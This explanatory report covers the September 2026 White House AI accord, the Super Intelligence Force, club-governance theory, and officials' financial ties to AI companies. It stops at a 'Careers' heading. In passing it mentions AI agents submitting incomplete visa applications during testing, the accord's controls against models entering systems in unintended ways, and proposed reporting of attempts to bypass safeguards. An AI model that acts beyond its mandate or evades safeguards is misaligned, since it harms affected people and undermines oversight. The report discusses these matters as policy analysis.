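# Close ties between governments and leading AI companies in voluntary oversight, and the conflict-of-interest rules that would address them

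## Voluntary oversight of frontier AI and the government's part in it

Voluntary oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of checks that AI developers accept by agreement and can abandon without legal penalty. It mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the United States, its main instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("the accord"), which President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026.

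The officials who run this kind of arrangement may have ties to the companies, such as shares, a past or hoped-for job, political donations or friendship. An official has a conflict of interest when a private interest like these could improperly influence a public duty, whether or not it does. Governments have long had rules on these conflicts. How well the rules fit a voluntary agreement, and how much harm ties do where the rules leave gaps, depend first on what the government does under the agreement.

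Governments have relied on voluntary agreements partly because they had nothing faster. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, traces the approach to the premise in 2023 that federal regulation could not keep up with new models. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that developers understand their systems in ways that regulators and outsiders may not, so detailed technical rules could soon be obsolete. Agreements are also easier to reach because there are few enough frontier developers for a president to invite their heads to one lunch.

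Voluntary oversight also has clear weaknesses. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that a company can sign and then do nothing, do part of what it promised, or act in ways that nobody outside can verify, while its signature gives the impression of serious action. The European Union instead imposed binding duties through its AI Act. In the United States, voluntary oversight is the main federal approach to frontier models, but several states have passed laws that also put pressure on developers.

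### From the 2023 commitments to the June 2026 order

Voluntary oversight of frontier AI in the United States began under President Joe Biden, whose White House secured commitments in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies made eight commitments. They promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, share information about risks with each other and with governments, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-made content, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The commitments were to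 last until regulation on the same matters came into force.

Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledge, told Sanger that the White House knew at the time that pledges would not be enough, and that Biden therefore added an executive order. Trump rescinded the order after he took office, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

Wang and colleagues later assessed how well the companies had kept the eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim from the text, and checked whether each company's own public documents showed that it had met each one. This required 480 judgements across 16 companies. Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently for each company and agreed on 363 judgements (75.6%); the whole team settled the rest. The evidence ran to 31 December 2024, so the results don't cover what the companies have done since.

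The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, ahead of Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which had had the least time, came last with 13.3%. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. On the security of model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper puts the average for that commitment at 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure fits its other numbers: if eleven companies score zero and none of the other five meets all three indicators, the average cannot exceed 20.8%.)

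A company could keep a commitment and still score zero in this scheme, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. The companies had not promised to publish what they did, except under the commitment on public reporting, and they have good reason to keep quiet about how they guard their models' weights. Other scores were too generous, since most companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. The 53% could therefore be too high or too low. These doubts don't seem to me to affect the finding that the White House had created no mechanism to monitor the commitments or inform the public about them, and that an outside team had to piece the record together from company websites.

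The US AI Safety Institute, a small unit in the Commerce Department, was the nearest thing to an official check. Its job was to create standards for new models and test them before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda that gave the institute direct access to their models for risk assessments. Of the 16 companies in the study, only these two earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. The institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Sanger calls it "a bit player" in the debates of 2026 and notes that Britain has a far larger and more powerful institution for the same work.

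In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary regime under which the government would scrutinise frontier models before their public release. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets the order as a reaction to the cybersecurity risks of such models. It is debatable how voluntary the administration's wider practice is. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a "de facto" licensing system for AI models whose framework the administration had still not published by 13 October. It was unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

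### The accord of September 2026

The accord is subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to the Associated Press, Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Brockman is OpenAI's president; its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign. All six companies except xAI had already signed the 2023 commitments.

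Some of the executives who came to the White House that day did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists among them Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir, and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella. Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir had made the 2023 commitments.

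The text is short, 308 words by the count of AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter critical of the deal. Its core is "four layers of controls and audits", which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
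2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. Who would choose and pay this auditor is a question of its own.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors oversees the whole, receives the reports of the internal team and the auditors, and ensures that the company remedies what they find.

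*Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, an analysis in Homeland Security News Wire by a former official of CFIUS, argues that nobody could ever show that a company had breached the accord's central sentence. That sentence reads "we believe each company should implement" the four layers, and the former official argues that a government lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should" for this reason. CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks, also negotiates agreements with companies, but by law those must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. According to the analysis, the accord uses the word "will" only in a promise to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices.

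That reading is fair about the central sentence but slightly too harsh on the whole text, because near the end the signatories also declare that their companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires the controls and audits. But the accord provides no way to tell whether a company has kept that promise. It sets no penalties or deadlines, designates no agency to supervise compliance, establishes no government certification, names no auditors and, as the National Law Review notes, contains no detailed technical standards for an auditor to test against. Its only remark on later legislation is that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps".

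Trump gave the other details orally. He called the accord "morally binding", spoke of a committee of about ten people to watch over the effort, and said he would consult the industry and then name someone to oversee the agreement. Sanger reports a further commitment to embed outside experts in the development process with the power to blow the whistle, and considers it an advance on 2023. That commitment does not appear in any of the four layers.

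Commentators disagree mainly over whether the document goes far enough. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path towards a standard of self-regulation, though one with open questions. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. AI Central argues that codifying the terms later would favour the incumbents who wrote them. The Associated Press observed that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before, so it is hard to say how much the signing changed.

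### The Super Intelligence Force and the December milestones

Five days after the signing, on 4 October, Trump announced a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force. ("Super intelligence" is the term that he has ordered the executive branch to use in place of "artificial intelligence".) Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times, drawing on reports of the force's charter, names three vice chairs:

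- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection and competition agency;
- Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering at the Pentagon;
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which runs the federal civil service.

Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. The same account lists two external participants: David Sacks, formerly Trump's "AI czar", and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. The White House had released little detail, so the vice chairs' titles and the external participants' names come from press reports of the charter.

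The force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, a period that ends on 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. The report is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The reported charter also proposes that the force examine whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Trump promised that the force would consult widely, and Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) mentions consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure alongside the AI companies.

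Clayton has described the job as both policing AI companies and holding a candid dialogue with them, two roles that are hard to combine. In an interview on 17 October, reported by MeriTalk, he said that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", and he raised mandatory incident reporting. He gave the example of Anthropic's AI agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. He said the government had immediately told the company to help those affected and prevent it from happening again. He also asked for a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue that would keep the government informed without holding companies back. Ferguson is in a similar position. According to AI Central, the FTC disclosed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies.

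On 3 December 2026 members of the task force met all six signatories, and the White House afterwards published dates for some of the accord's steps. The wording, as CNA reported it, varies from step to step:

| The companies' undertaking | Step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "agreed to" | form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| "agreed to" | announce a process for putting internal controls in place, to monitor alignment in critical areas and keep models from entering systems in unexpected ways | 31 December 2026 |
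| "committed to" | have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| "will aim to" | have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The dates are a real addition to a text that had none, but the commitments are uneven. The December date for internal controls is just for announcing a process, and the wording is weakest for the one step in which anyone reviews compliance. Even if the boards meet on time, that may be only a day before the task force's report is due, too late for their findings to inform it much.

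### What the government decides

The accord gives officials no power to fine a company or stop a model. The government still makes four kinds of decisions under such an arrangement, and an official's ties could affect them.

The government helps choose which companies participate. The White House sought out companies in successive rounds in 2023, and in 2026 it decided whom to invite to the lunch. Being included has commercial value because participants can shape the standards that the signatories have promised to write together, before other companies learn of them. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

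Officials also receive confidential information. Under the memoranda with the Commerce Department's institute, they could examine models directly. From the incident reports that Clayton wants, they would learn about a developer's failures, possibly before customers or investors did. They have to decide whom to tell and how hard to press the company in the meantime.

The government then vouches for the companies. Because there is no certification and no duty to publish audits, much of what the public learns about compliance comes from statements like that of 3 December. In that statement, task force members and the companies also repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may well be right, but few outsiders can check it. The government also has its own interests as a customer. According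 to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the Department of War announced in May 2026 that it had agreements to deploy the products of eight AI companies on its classified networks.

Finally, officials decide whether to seek binding rules. Biden's White House issued an executive order within months of announcing its voluntary commitments. The accord leaves that decision for an unspecified later date, although Congress is already considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that contains many of the same principles. The task force's advice on mandatory reporting and the dangers of overregulation could influence whether the six companies' promises become legal obligations.

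## What club governance is

Club governance is rule-making by a small, selected group of officials and insiders who deal with each other informally and largely out of public view. The idea comes from research on trade talks, the British state and financial regulation, not AI. The clubs in that research differ, so whether the accord counts as one depends on which features define a club.

### Trade ministers, British gentlemen and bankers

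The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye described a "club model" of international cooperation in a 2001 essay, included in Keohane's *Power and Governance in a Partially Globalized World* (2002). From 1944 onwards, cabinet ministers who worked on the same subject met to make rules for it. At first they came from a fairly small number of rich countries. Trade ministers dominated the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), finance ministers ran the International Monetary Fund, and central bankers gathered at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. They negotiated in secret and reported the result to their parliaments and publics.

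This kept out officials from other departments, who mostly didn't mind because they had clubs of their own. It also kept out the public, who learned of an agreement only once it was complete and could not tell what their negotiators had asked for or how hard they had pressed. Negotiators can "wink", Keohane and Nye's term for signalling to each other that a demand is only for show, and people who can't see these signals can't judge how well a negotiator represented them.

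Keohane and Nye nevertheless call the club model a great success, judged by the cooperation it achieved. Secrecy let ministers put together package deals that protectionist interests would otherwise have broken up, and the world became more prosperous and probably more peaceful as a result. But people increasingly questioned the model's legitimacy as its rules came to affect them more. By the time of the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization (WTO) in Seattle, poorer countries wanted to join the negotiations and campaigners wanted their views heard. The working-paper version, *Between Centralization and Fragmentation* (Nye and Keohane 2001), calls the model an "ideal type", a deliberate simplification that real institutions match only in part.

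According to the publisher's summary, *The British Regulatory State*, by the British political scientist Michael Moran, starts from the observation that Britain became a formal democracy at the start of the twentieth century but government remained oligarchic in practice until the 1970s. In *Mick Moran*, a memoir of Moran's life and work, Sanders (2019) explains that this "club government" was held together by shared values, schooling and sometimes actual gentlemen's clubs. Its members left the professions and the City of London, the financial district, to regulate themselves. Until 1980, two-thirds of directors in finance appeared in Burke's Peerage, a directory of titled families.

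Moran's earlier work on banking gives an example of the harm club governance can do. In 1971 the Bank of England removed the ceiling on bank lending and relied on interest rates instead. Lending on property rose by 400%, against 50% for industry, and the property bubble burst in late 1973. Moran mainly blamed the government's "excessive trust in the independent capacity of bankers to act prudently". He was just as critical of the regulators that Britain created after the club system, from the 1980s onwards. They had formal powers, but companies found ways to comply on paper only, and traditional elites captured some of the new institutions.

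The third account is the closest to AI oversight, because its clubs include both regulators and the people they regulate. Tsingou's *Club Model Politics and Global Financial Governance* studies the peer networks of the people who write the rules for global finance. Members broadly respect who is in and who is out, and don't mind whether someone works in the public or the private sector. They debate among themselves what good regulation is, and their ideas emerge as coherent policy programmes. *The Club Rules in Global Financial Governance* (2014) applies this to the reforms after the 2008 financial crisis: the community that had shaped the old rules also produced the ideas for the new ones, and financial institutions kept their privileged position.

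One such network is the Group of Thirty, a private body of central bankers, private bankers and academics that holds closed meetings twice a year. In 2018 the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, closed a case on whether Mario Draghi could belong to it while he was president of the European Central Bank (ECB). Membership was by invitation only, the names of the trustees who controlled it were secret, and some members came from banks that the ECB supervised.

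The ECB replied that the exchanges improved its understanding of the world economy, that Draghi took no part in the working groups, and that the group had begun to publish agendas and summaries of its meetings. The Ombudsman accepted that contact was useful, but said an ECB official could learn just as much by attending some of the group's events without being a member, and that membership could make citizens doubt the bank's independence. The ECB did not change its position, and the Ombudsman confirmed her finding of maladministration.

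### Four tests

Four tests for club governance follow from these accounts:

1. Membership is selected. Those already inside, or the official who convenes them, decide who takes part, and an outsider cannot qualify by meeting a published condition.
2. Dealings are informal. Members rely on personal contact and understandings more than on legal powers, fixed procedures and written duties.
3. Members share an outlook. They largely agree on what the problem is and which remedies are reasonable, including across the line between government and industry.
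4. Outside scrutiny is limited. The public sees results but not the positions, evidence and reasoning behind them.

All three accounts support the tests of selection and limited scrutiny. Informality is strong in Moran's and Tsingou's clubs but weaker in the trade club, which produced binding treaties. Shared outlook is the hardest to establish from outside, since members may agree because the club has shaped their views or because the evidence is good.

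No single test is enough to identify club governance. The justices of the US Supreme Court, for instance, are few and deliberate in private. But Keohane and Nye point out that legal scholars can hold them to account because the justices publish their reasoning and disagreements.

### How a club differs from capture, self-regulation, corporatism and a cartel

Club governance differs from regulatory capture. A club is a way of organising decisions, and it may serve the public well. Capture is an outcome in which an industry, through its own actions, steers its overseer's decisions in the industry's favour and away from the public interest. It can also occur in a formal agency that holds open hearings. Clubs plausibly make capture easier to achieve and harder to detect, but showing that a particular club is captured still requires evidence of what its members decided and why.

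Industry self-regulation needs no government. *Industry self-regulation without sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) defines it as "the voluntary association of firms to control their collective action". Much of the accord fits that definition, since the companies are to check themselves. The accord is also a matter of club governance because the White House selected the participants, helps set the dates and reports on progress to the public.

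Under corporatism, private groups also make policy with the government, but as recognised representatives of their members. The usual example is a national employers' federation and a trade union confederation bargaining with ministers. The six executives who signed the accord spoke for their own companies, and nobody negotiated with them on behalf of workers or users.

A cartel is an agreement between competitors to limit competition, for example on price or output, and its members usually hide it from officials. But clubs and cartels can support each other. Moran found that cartels were widespread in British finance after 1918 and that the club's social unity supported them.

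### Green clubs and the Responsible Care programme

"Club" also has a more favourable meaning in economics. Members of a club can share a "club good" without interfering with each other's use of it, and they can exclude non-members. *The strength of weakness* (2020) describes one example, the economist William Nordhaus's proposal for a climate club that would charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-member countries. Members would trade on better terms than non-members, which would give countries a reason to join.

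Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash applied the idea to companies. In their "green clubs", a company commits to a costly environmental standard beyond what the law requires and in return gains a good reputation that non-members cannot claim. Their main example is ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard, for which outside auditors certify companies. The reputation is valuable only if the standard is costly to meet and the club catches members who fail to follow it. In most respects a green club is the opposite of club governance, because any company that meets the published standard can join and the members want the public to know about the club.

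The US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the best-known case of a club with a standard but no penalties. The industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched it in 1988, according to Trellis' *Responsible Care Progress Report 2000*, and required every member to take part. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) dates the start to 1989 and explains the programme as a response to the public's poor opinion of the industry. More generally, Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government see as lacking self-control, untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

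King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked by comparing members of the association with chemical companies outside it. They used the emissions that US plants had to report to the government's Toxics Release Inventory from 1987 to 1996. The companies that joined tended to pollute more than others to begin with, so they had more room to improve. But members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

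Their explanation is that members could benefit from the programme's reputation without contributing to it. Lenox lists three versions of the problem: adverse selection (poor performers join to hide behind the group's good name), moral hazard (members make less effort after joining) and free riding (each member leaves the demanding work to the others). Peer pressure was supposed to prevent this, but King and Lenox conclude that it was not enough and that self-regulation "is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions".

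Later plant-level research found no benefit from membership either. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution intensity by 7–9% relative to other plants, while the average for all plants was falling by about 6% a year. The programme also did poorly on openness, although a former president of the association had invited the public to "track us". For PIRG's *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (1998), campaigners telephoned 187 member facilities with seven basic questions, and at 72 of them (39%) they could not reach anyone to answer.

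The comparison calls for caution because companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that the data don't capture. It would also understate the programme's effect if the programme raised expectations of the whole industry, since non-members would have improved too. Lenox told the Duke University student newspaper that the industry as a whole was becoming cleaner, though he credited mainly public pressure and more efficient production. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded that it had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

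Unlike the early Responsible Care programme, the accord provides for an external auditor from the start. But like that programme, it has no penalties, and nobody has to publish the audits. The accord's small membership may also matter. Journalists and customers follow each of the six signatories, whereas a chemical company could go unnoticed in a large association. This attention makes free riding harder when outsiders can see the result, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems. It helps much less with internal controls that only the company and its auditor see.

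### The tests applied to Basel, Brussels and the White House

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the accord all use rules that are voluntary in some sense, but some are much more like clubs than others.

| Test | Basel Committee | EU code of practice | The accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected membership | Yes | Only for some meetings | Yes |
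| Informality | In part | Little | Yes |
| Shared outlook | Largely | No | Unclear |
| Limited outside scrutiny | In part | In part | Largely |

The Basel Committee sets international standards for banks, including how much capital they should hold against losses. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten rich countries created it at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt. It meets at the Bank for International Settlements, one of Keohane and Nye's original examples of a club, and it decides which countries' authorities may join. Its standards have no legal force until national authorities adopt them, so the arrangement is legally informal, but the committee follows a written charter, publishes draft standards and invites comments on them. Its meetings are closed. The members share a profession and much of its thinking, even when they defend their own countries'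 banks.

Basel is therefore a club in Keohane and Nye's sense but only partly in Tsingou's, because banks, unlike the regulated companies under the accord, do not sit on the body that writes the standards. Bankers can still influence its members through lobbying, past or future jobs, or forums like the Group of Thirty.

The EU code looks much less like a club. Companies that provide general-purpose AI models can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office invited interested parties to apply to take part in drafting it, and nearly 1,000 did, including companies, academics, rights holders and campaign groups. Independent experts chaired the working groups, and the Commission published successive drafts before the final version of July 2025. Participants disagreed openly. Groups representing authors and artists found the copyright provisions too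 weak, while Meta refused to sign because it thought the code went beyond the law.

Even so, not everyone had the same access. The model providers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs as well as the general meetings. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, objected in 2025 that this gave large technology companies a structural advantage, since most other participants had to rely on written comments and questions in large online meetings. The Commission said the workshops were held because the providers are the main addressees of the code, and that the other participants would receive minutes.

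Providers know which measures are workable, which is a good reason to consult them separately, but it doesn't show that others had an equal chance to answer what the providers said. Reading the minutes is a poor substitute for attending the meetings. This seems to be an open process with a more selective one inside it, which a count of the participants would not reveal.

The accord clearly meets the first two tests. The White House decided whom to invite, and neither it nor the companies have published conditions under which a seventh company could sign. The accord has no legal force, and the president announced several of its terms only orally.

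Scrutiny is limited too, though less than in the classic clubs. The accord's text and the December dates are public, but the meetings are closed and, for now, so are the audits. Crowell & Moring point out that private plaintiffs, state attorneys general, federal agencies and congressional committees are increasingly active in investigating alleged harms from AI. Moran's bankers faced no comparable investigations. These investigators can compel answers about a particular incident, but they have no role in the accord's routine work.

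The accord has the form of a club, but it fits the model least well on shared outlook, which is at most beginning to develop. The signatories compete fiercely, and by September 2026 several of them had publicly asked for stricter federal oversight than the accord contains. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who sits on the Super Intelligence Force, is investigating some of them. The companies and the White House agreed on a voluntary approach, at least for now, but that may have been the most that either could get. If the signatories meet regularly, as they have promised, their views may converge.

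### The incumbency argument

Critics of the accord suspect that the six companies gain from it at the expense of companies outside it. The members of a club write its rules, and the members here are incumbents, or established market leaders. The critics' argument has three premises and fails if any is false.

The first premise is that the accord describes what its signatories already do. Frontier developers have safety teams, commission outside evaluations and report to their boards, so the accord's four layers would require little extra from them. This is broadly right but overstated. In December the signatories undertook to form an internal team and hire an external auditor, which suggests that not all of them had both. The third layer may be a real change, depending on how independent the auditor is.

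The second premise is that the description will become law. The accord leaves legislation for later, which Crowell & Moring read as declining to support it for now. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before Congress, resembles the accord, but it also resembles state laws. Illinois requires safety audits and California has created a process for validating AI auditors, so some of these ideas were already in legislation, or headed there, without the accord. Lawmakers could adopt all four layers without copying them from the six companies. The premise would be stronger if Congress adopted details that the signatories had worked out in their own meetings, such as what counts as an adequate control.

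The third premise is that rivals would bear the cost. An internal audit team or a board committee costs roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a billion, so it is a greater burden for a small company. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may lack the organisation needed for the four layers. The effect on rivals also depends heavily on whom a law would cover. Crowell & Moring note that the accord purports to speak for companies "training and deploying frontier models". Far more companies deploy such models than train them, so a law with that reach could impose duties on thousands of companies that had no part in writing it.

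If all three premises hold, the advantage could grow over time. Keohane and Nye describe this process in trade, where each round of liberalisation strengthened the exporters and multinational companies that favoured it and weakened their opponents before the next round. A law that drove out smaller AI developers would likewise leave fewer of them to object when Congress revised it.

Ferguson has reportedly made a version of this argument himself, calling the leading developers' campaign for safety rules a "moat" strategy, meaning that the cost of compliance would keep competitors out. His charge carries some weight because he heads a competition agency, but it is an opinion, and no court or agency has made such a finding. It also makes the group look less like a cosy club, since Ferguson attended the White House lunch and sits on the task force.

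The plaintiffs in the antitrust suits over "pacing" allege something that resembles a cartel, in which competitors agree to produce less, or more slowly, than they would if each acted alone. The moat argument, by contrast, is that incumbents use legislation to raise their rivals' costs. US antitrust law generally protects companies that lobby for a law, even when they do so to hurt competitors. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that this protection does not automatically cover standards that companies write among themselves. The signatories' regular meetings are therefore more exposed to antitrust claims than their lobbying is. A court would still need proof that the companies agreed to restrain competition, since each may also have slowed down independently for the same reason.

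The best reply to the incumbency argument is that safety duties may properly fall first on the largest developers. They train the most capable models, so they are the most likely to cause the worst accidents, and they can best afford the checks. A law that applied only above a certain level of capability or spending would burden the six signatories and spare most of their rivals, which would make it easier for those rivals to compete. If a small company trained a model as dangerous as theirs, there would be good reason to hold it to the same standard, even if that hurt competition.

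This reply holds for duties that reduce risk, but not for duties that mainly reproduce the signatories' own way of organising themselves. Testing whether a model can assist in cyberattacks makes sense at a company of any size. A separate board committee may make sense at Google but very little at a start-up with three directors, where another kind of independent check could do the same job more cheaply. The six companies are poorly placed to tell these two kinds of duty apart, because they have already paid to set up the more expensive arrangements.

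## The ties between officials and AI companies

The officials who deal with the accord's six signatories belong to an administration with many links to the AI industry. The links are of five kinds:

- Shareholdings: an official, or the official's spouse, has a financial stake in an AI company.
- Careers: an official used to work for an AI company or invest in AI for a living, or leaves the government to do so.
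- Political money: AI companies, or the people who run and fund them, pay for a politician's campaign or for groups that support it.
- Personal access: a company's leaders can reach an official directly, through meetings, calls or friendship, without going through a procedure open to others.
- Government dependence: the government itself needs the companies, as suppliers, as a source of economic growth or for an advantage over other countries.

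Government dependence differs from the rest because no official has to gain anything personally for it to exist.

### Shareholdings

Senior US officials must publicly report their financial interests. The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica used these reports to build the database behind *Explore Financial Disclosures From President Trump and 2,300 of His Appointees*, which covered 2,326 appointees at its update of 29 October 2026. In November 2026, ProPublica counted 380 political appointees in these records with ties to Nvidia (about one in six), more than 320 with ties to Alphabet, Google's parent company (about one in seven), and more than 240 with ties to Meta (about one in ten).

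The counts include appointees whose spouses hold the shares, and people with "other financial connections" to a company, which can be much weaker links than owning stock. The three counts can't be added together because one person can appear in all of them. The reports date from different times, and some officials have since sold their shares.

A disclosed holding is a conflict of interest only if the official has a public duty that could affect its value. An ambassador to Costa Rica, for example, has few opportunities to help Nvidia. Melinda Hildebrand, who was appointed to that post, reported between $5 million and $25 million in Nvidia stock in April 2025 and sold it that November, according to CBS News' *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock*.

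Steve Pearce, who directs the Bureau of Land Management, is closer to having a conflict. His most recent public disclosure, from October 2025, listed shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, and his agency is reviewing permit applications for about 15 data centres. He has pledged to sell many of his AI investments, but not his stake in a property company that has managed land purchases for data centres. An agency spokesperson told ProPublica that Pearce complies with all ethics requirements, and objected to "conflating lawful disclosure of financial holdings with an actual conflict of interest". That is a fair objection to reading the totals as 380 conflicts, but a weaker defence of Pearce keeping his stake in the property company while his agency decides on data centre permits.

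The totals don't show whether the people who run the accord hold shares in its signatories, which matters most for the accord. Vice President Vance, a member of the Super Intelligence Force, reported $1 million to $5 million in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, according to CBS News. Nvidia is one of the index's largest components, but a holding spread over 500 companies gives him little reason to favour one of them. Several senior advisers at the Commerce Department, which houses the government's model-testing centre, CAISI, reported selling large Nvidia positions in 2025.

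The totals also leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important companies, which were still preparing to list their shares in October 2026. Until a company lists, an official who owns part of it most likely does so through a venture capital fund, and someone who reads the fund's name on a disclosure form may not know what the fund owns.

### The president's trades

Trump's own trades are on record first-hand in the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Executive Branch Personnel Public Financial Disclosure Report* (2026), the form on which he reported transactions from January to March 2026. It gives values only in broad ranges. These are some of the larger purchases of AI-related companies:

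| Company | Date of purchase | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 6 January | $500,001 to $1 million |
| Nvidia | 10 February | $1 million to $5 million |
| Alphabet | 9 January and 2 March | $500,001 to $1 million each |
| Meta | 2 March | $250,001 to $500,000 |
| Oracle | 17 March | $1 million to $5 million |
| Microsoft | 19 March | $1 million to $5 million |
| Amazon | 19 March | $1 million to $5 million |

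Bloomberg's *Trump bought Nvidia, Boeing, and Microsoft in flurry of transactions* (2026) reports that the quarter's biggest sales came on 10 February, when Trump sold holdings in Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in amounts between $5 million and $25 million. Mollman's *Trump Discloses Hundreds of Stock Trades, Including Nvidia, SpaceX* reports that Trump's accounts traded Nvidia again in September 2026, the month of the accord, and also traded SpaceX, the parent of xAI.

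In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Trump owned at least $12 million in Nvidia stock* (2026), a White House spokesman replied that outside institutions manage Trump's portfolio using computer models that copy indexes such as the Schwab 1000, and that neither Trump nor his family can influence what the managers buy or when.

The form neither confirms nor refutes this. It marks several purchases "unsolicited", including the January purchase of Nvidia and the March purchases of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Brokers use the term for trades they did not recommend. The label is slightly odd for accounts that simply follow a model, but it doesn't show that Trump gave the order, since a broker could also apply it to an order from an outside manager.

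Critics have also pointed to the timing. International Business Times UK's *Trump Bought Nvidia Stock* notes that the Nvidia purchase of 6 January came a week before the Commerce Department set up a framework for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to approved Chinese companies. The timing is weak evidence on its own, because Nvidia trades were so frequent that some would fall close to almost any decision about the company. CBS News counted more than 100 between January 2025 and September 2026, or about one every six days. Late reporting makes the timing harder to check. A reviewer's note on Trump's annual *Executive Branch Personnel Public Financial Disclosure Report* (2026) records that he paid late fees for transactions missing from his earlier reports.

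The size of Trump's Nvidia holding is better evidence of a tie to the company than the timing of any trade. According to a CNBC analysis cited in NDTV Profit's *Up To $97.5 Million In Nvidia Trades*, the holding grew from between $615,000 and $1.3 million at the end of 2024 to between $12.5 million and $58 million a year later, making it one of his three largest individual stock holdings.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 over reports about his private life that also raised security concerns. Trump pressed the board to reinstate him, and the shares rose more than 30% on the day Huang returned. CBS News estimates that Trump's own shares gained between $1.3 million and $14.8 million that day. Kathleen Clark, a law professor who specialises in government ethics, accused Trump of "explicitly using his power as president to benefit himself financially". Trump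 defended his intervention, saying that "we have to protect our geniuses" and that Nvidia helps keep the United States ahead of China.

If the White House's statement about independent managers is accurate, Trump does not pick his own trades. Clark's objection still stands, because Trump knows from his filings that he owns Nvidia stock when he decides how to treat the company. As Bloomberg notes, he did not sell his assets or move them into a blind trust, where an independent overseer would control them. The trades therefore establish a substantial tie to Nvidia, but they do not establish that financial gain motivated his decisions. The gain was small compared with his fortune, which Forbes puts at more than $6 billion, and he had other reasons to want Nvidia to recover, since he treats the stock market as a measure of his success.

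### Careers

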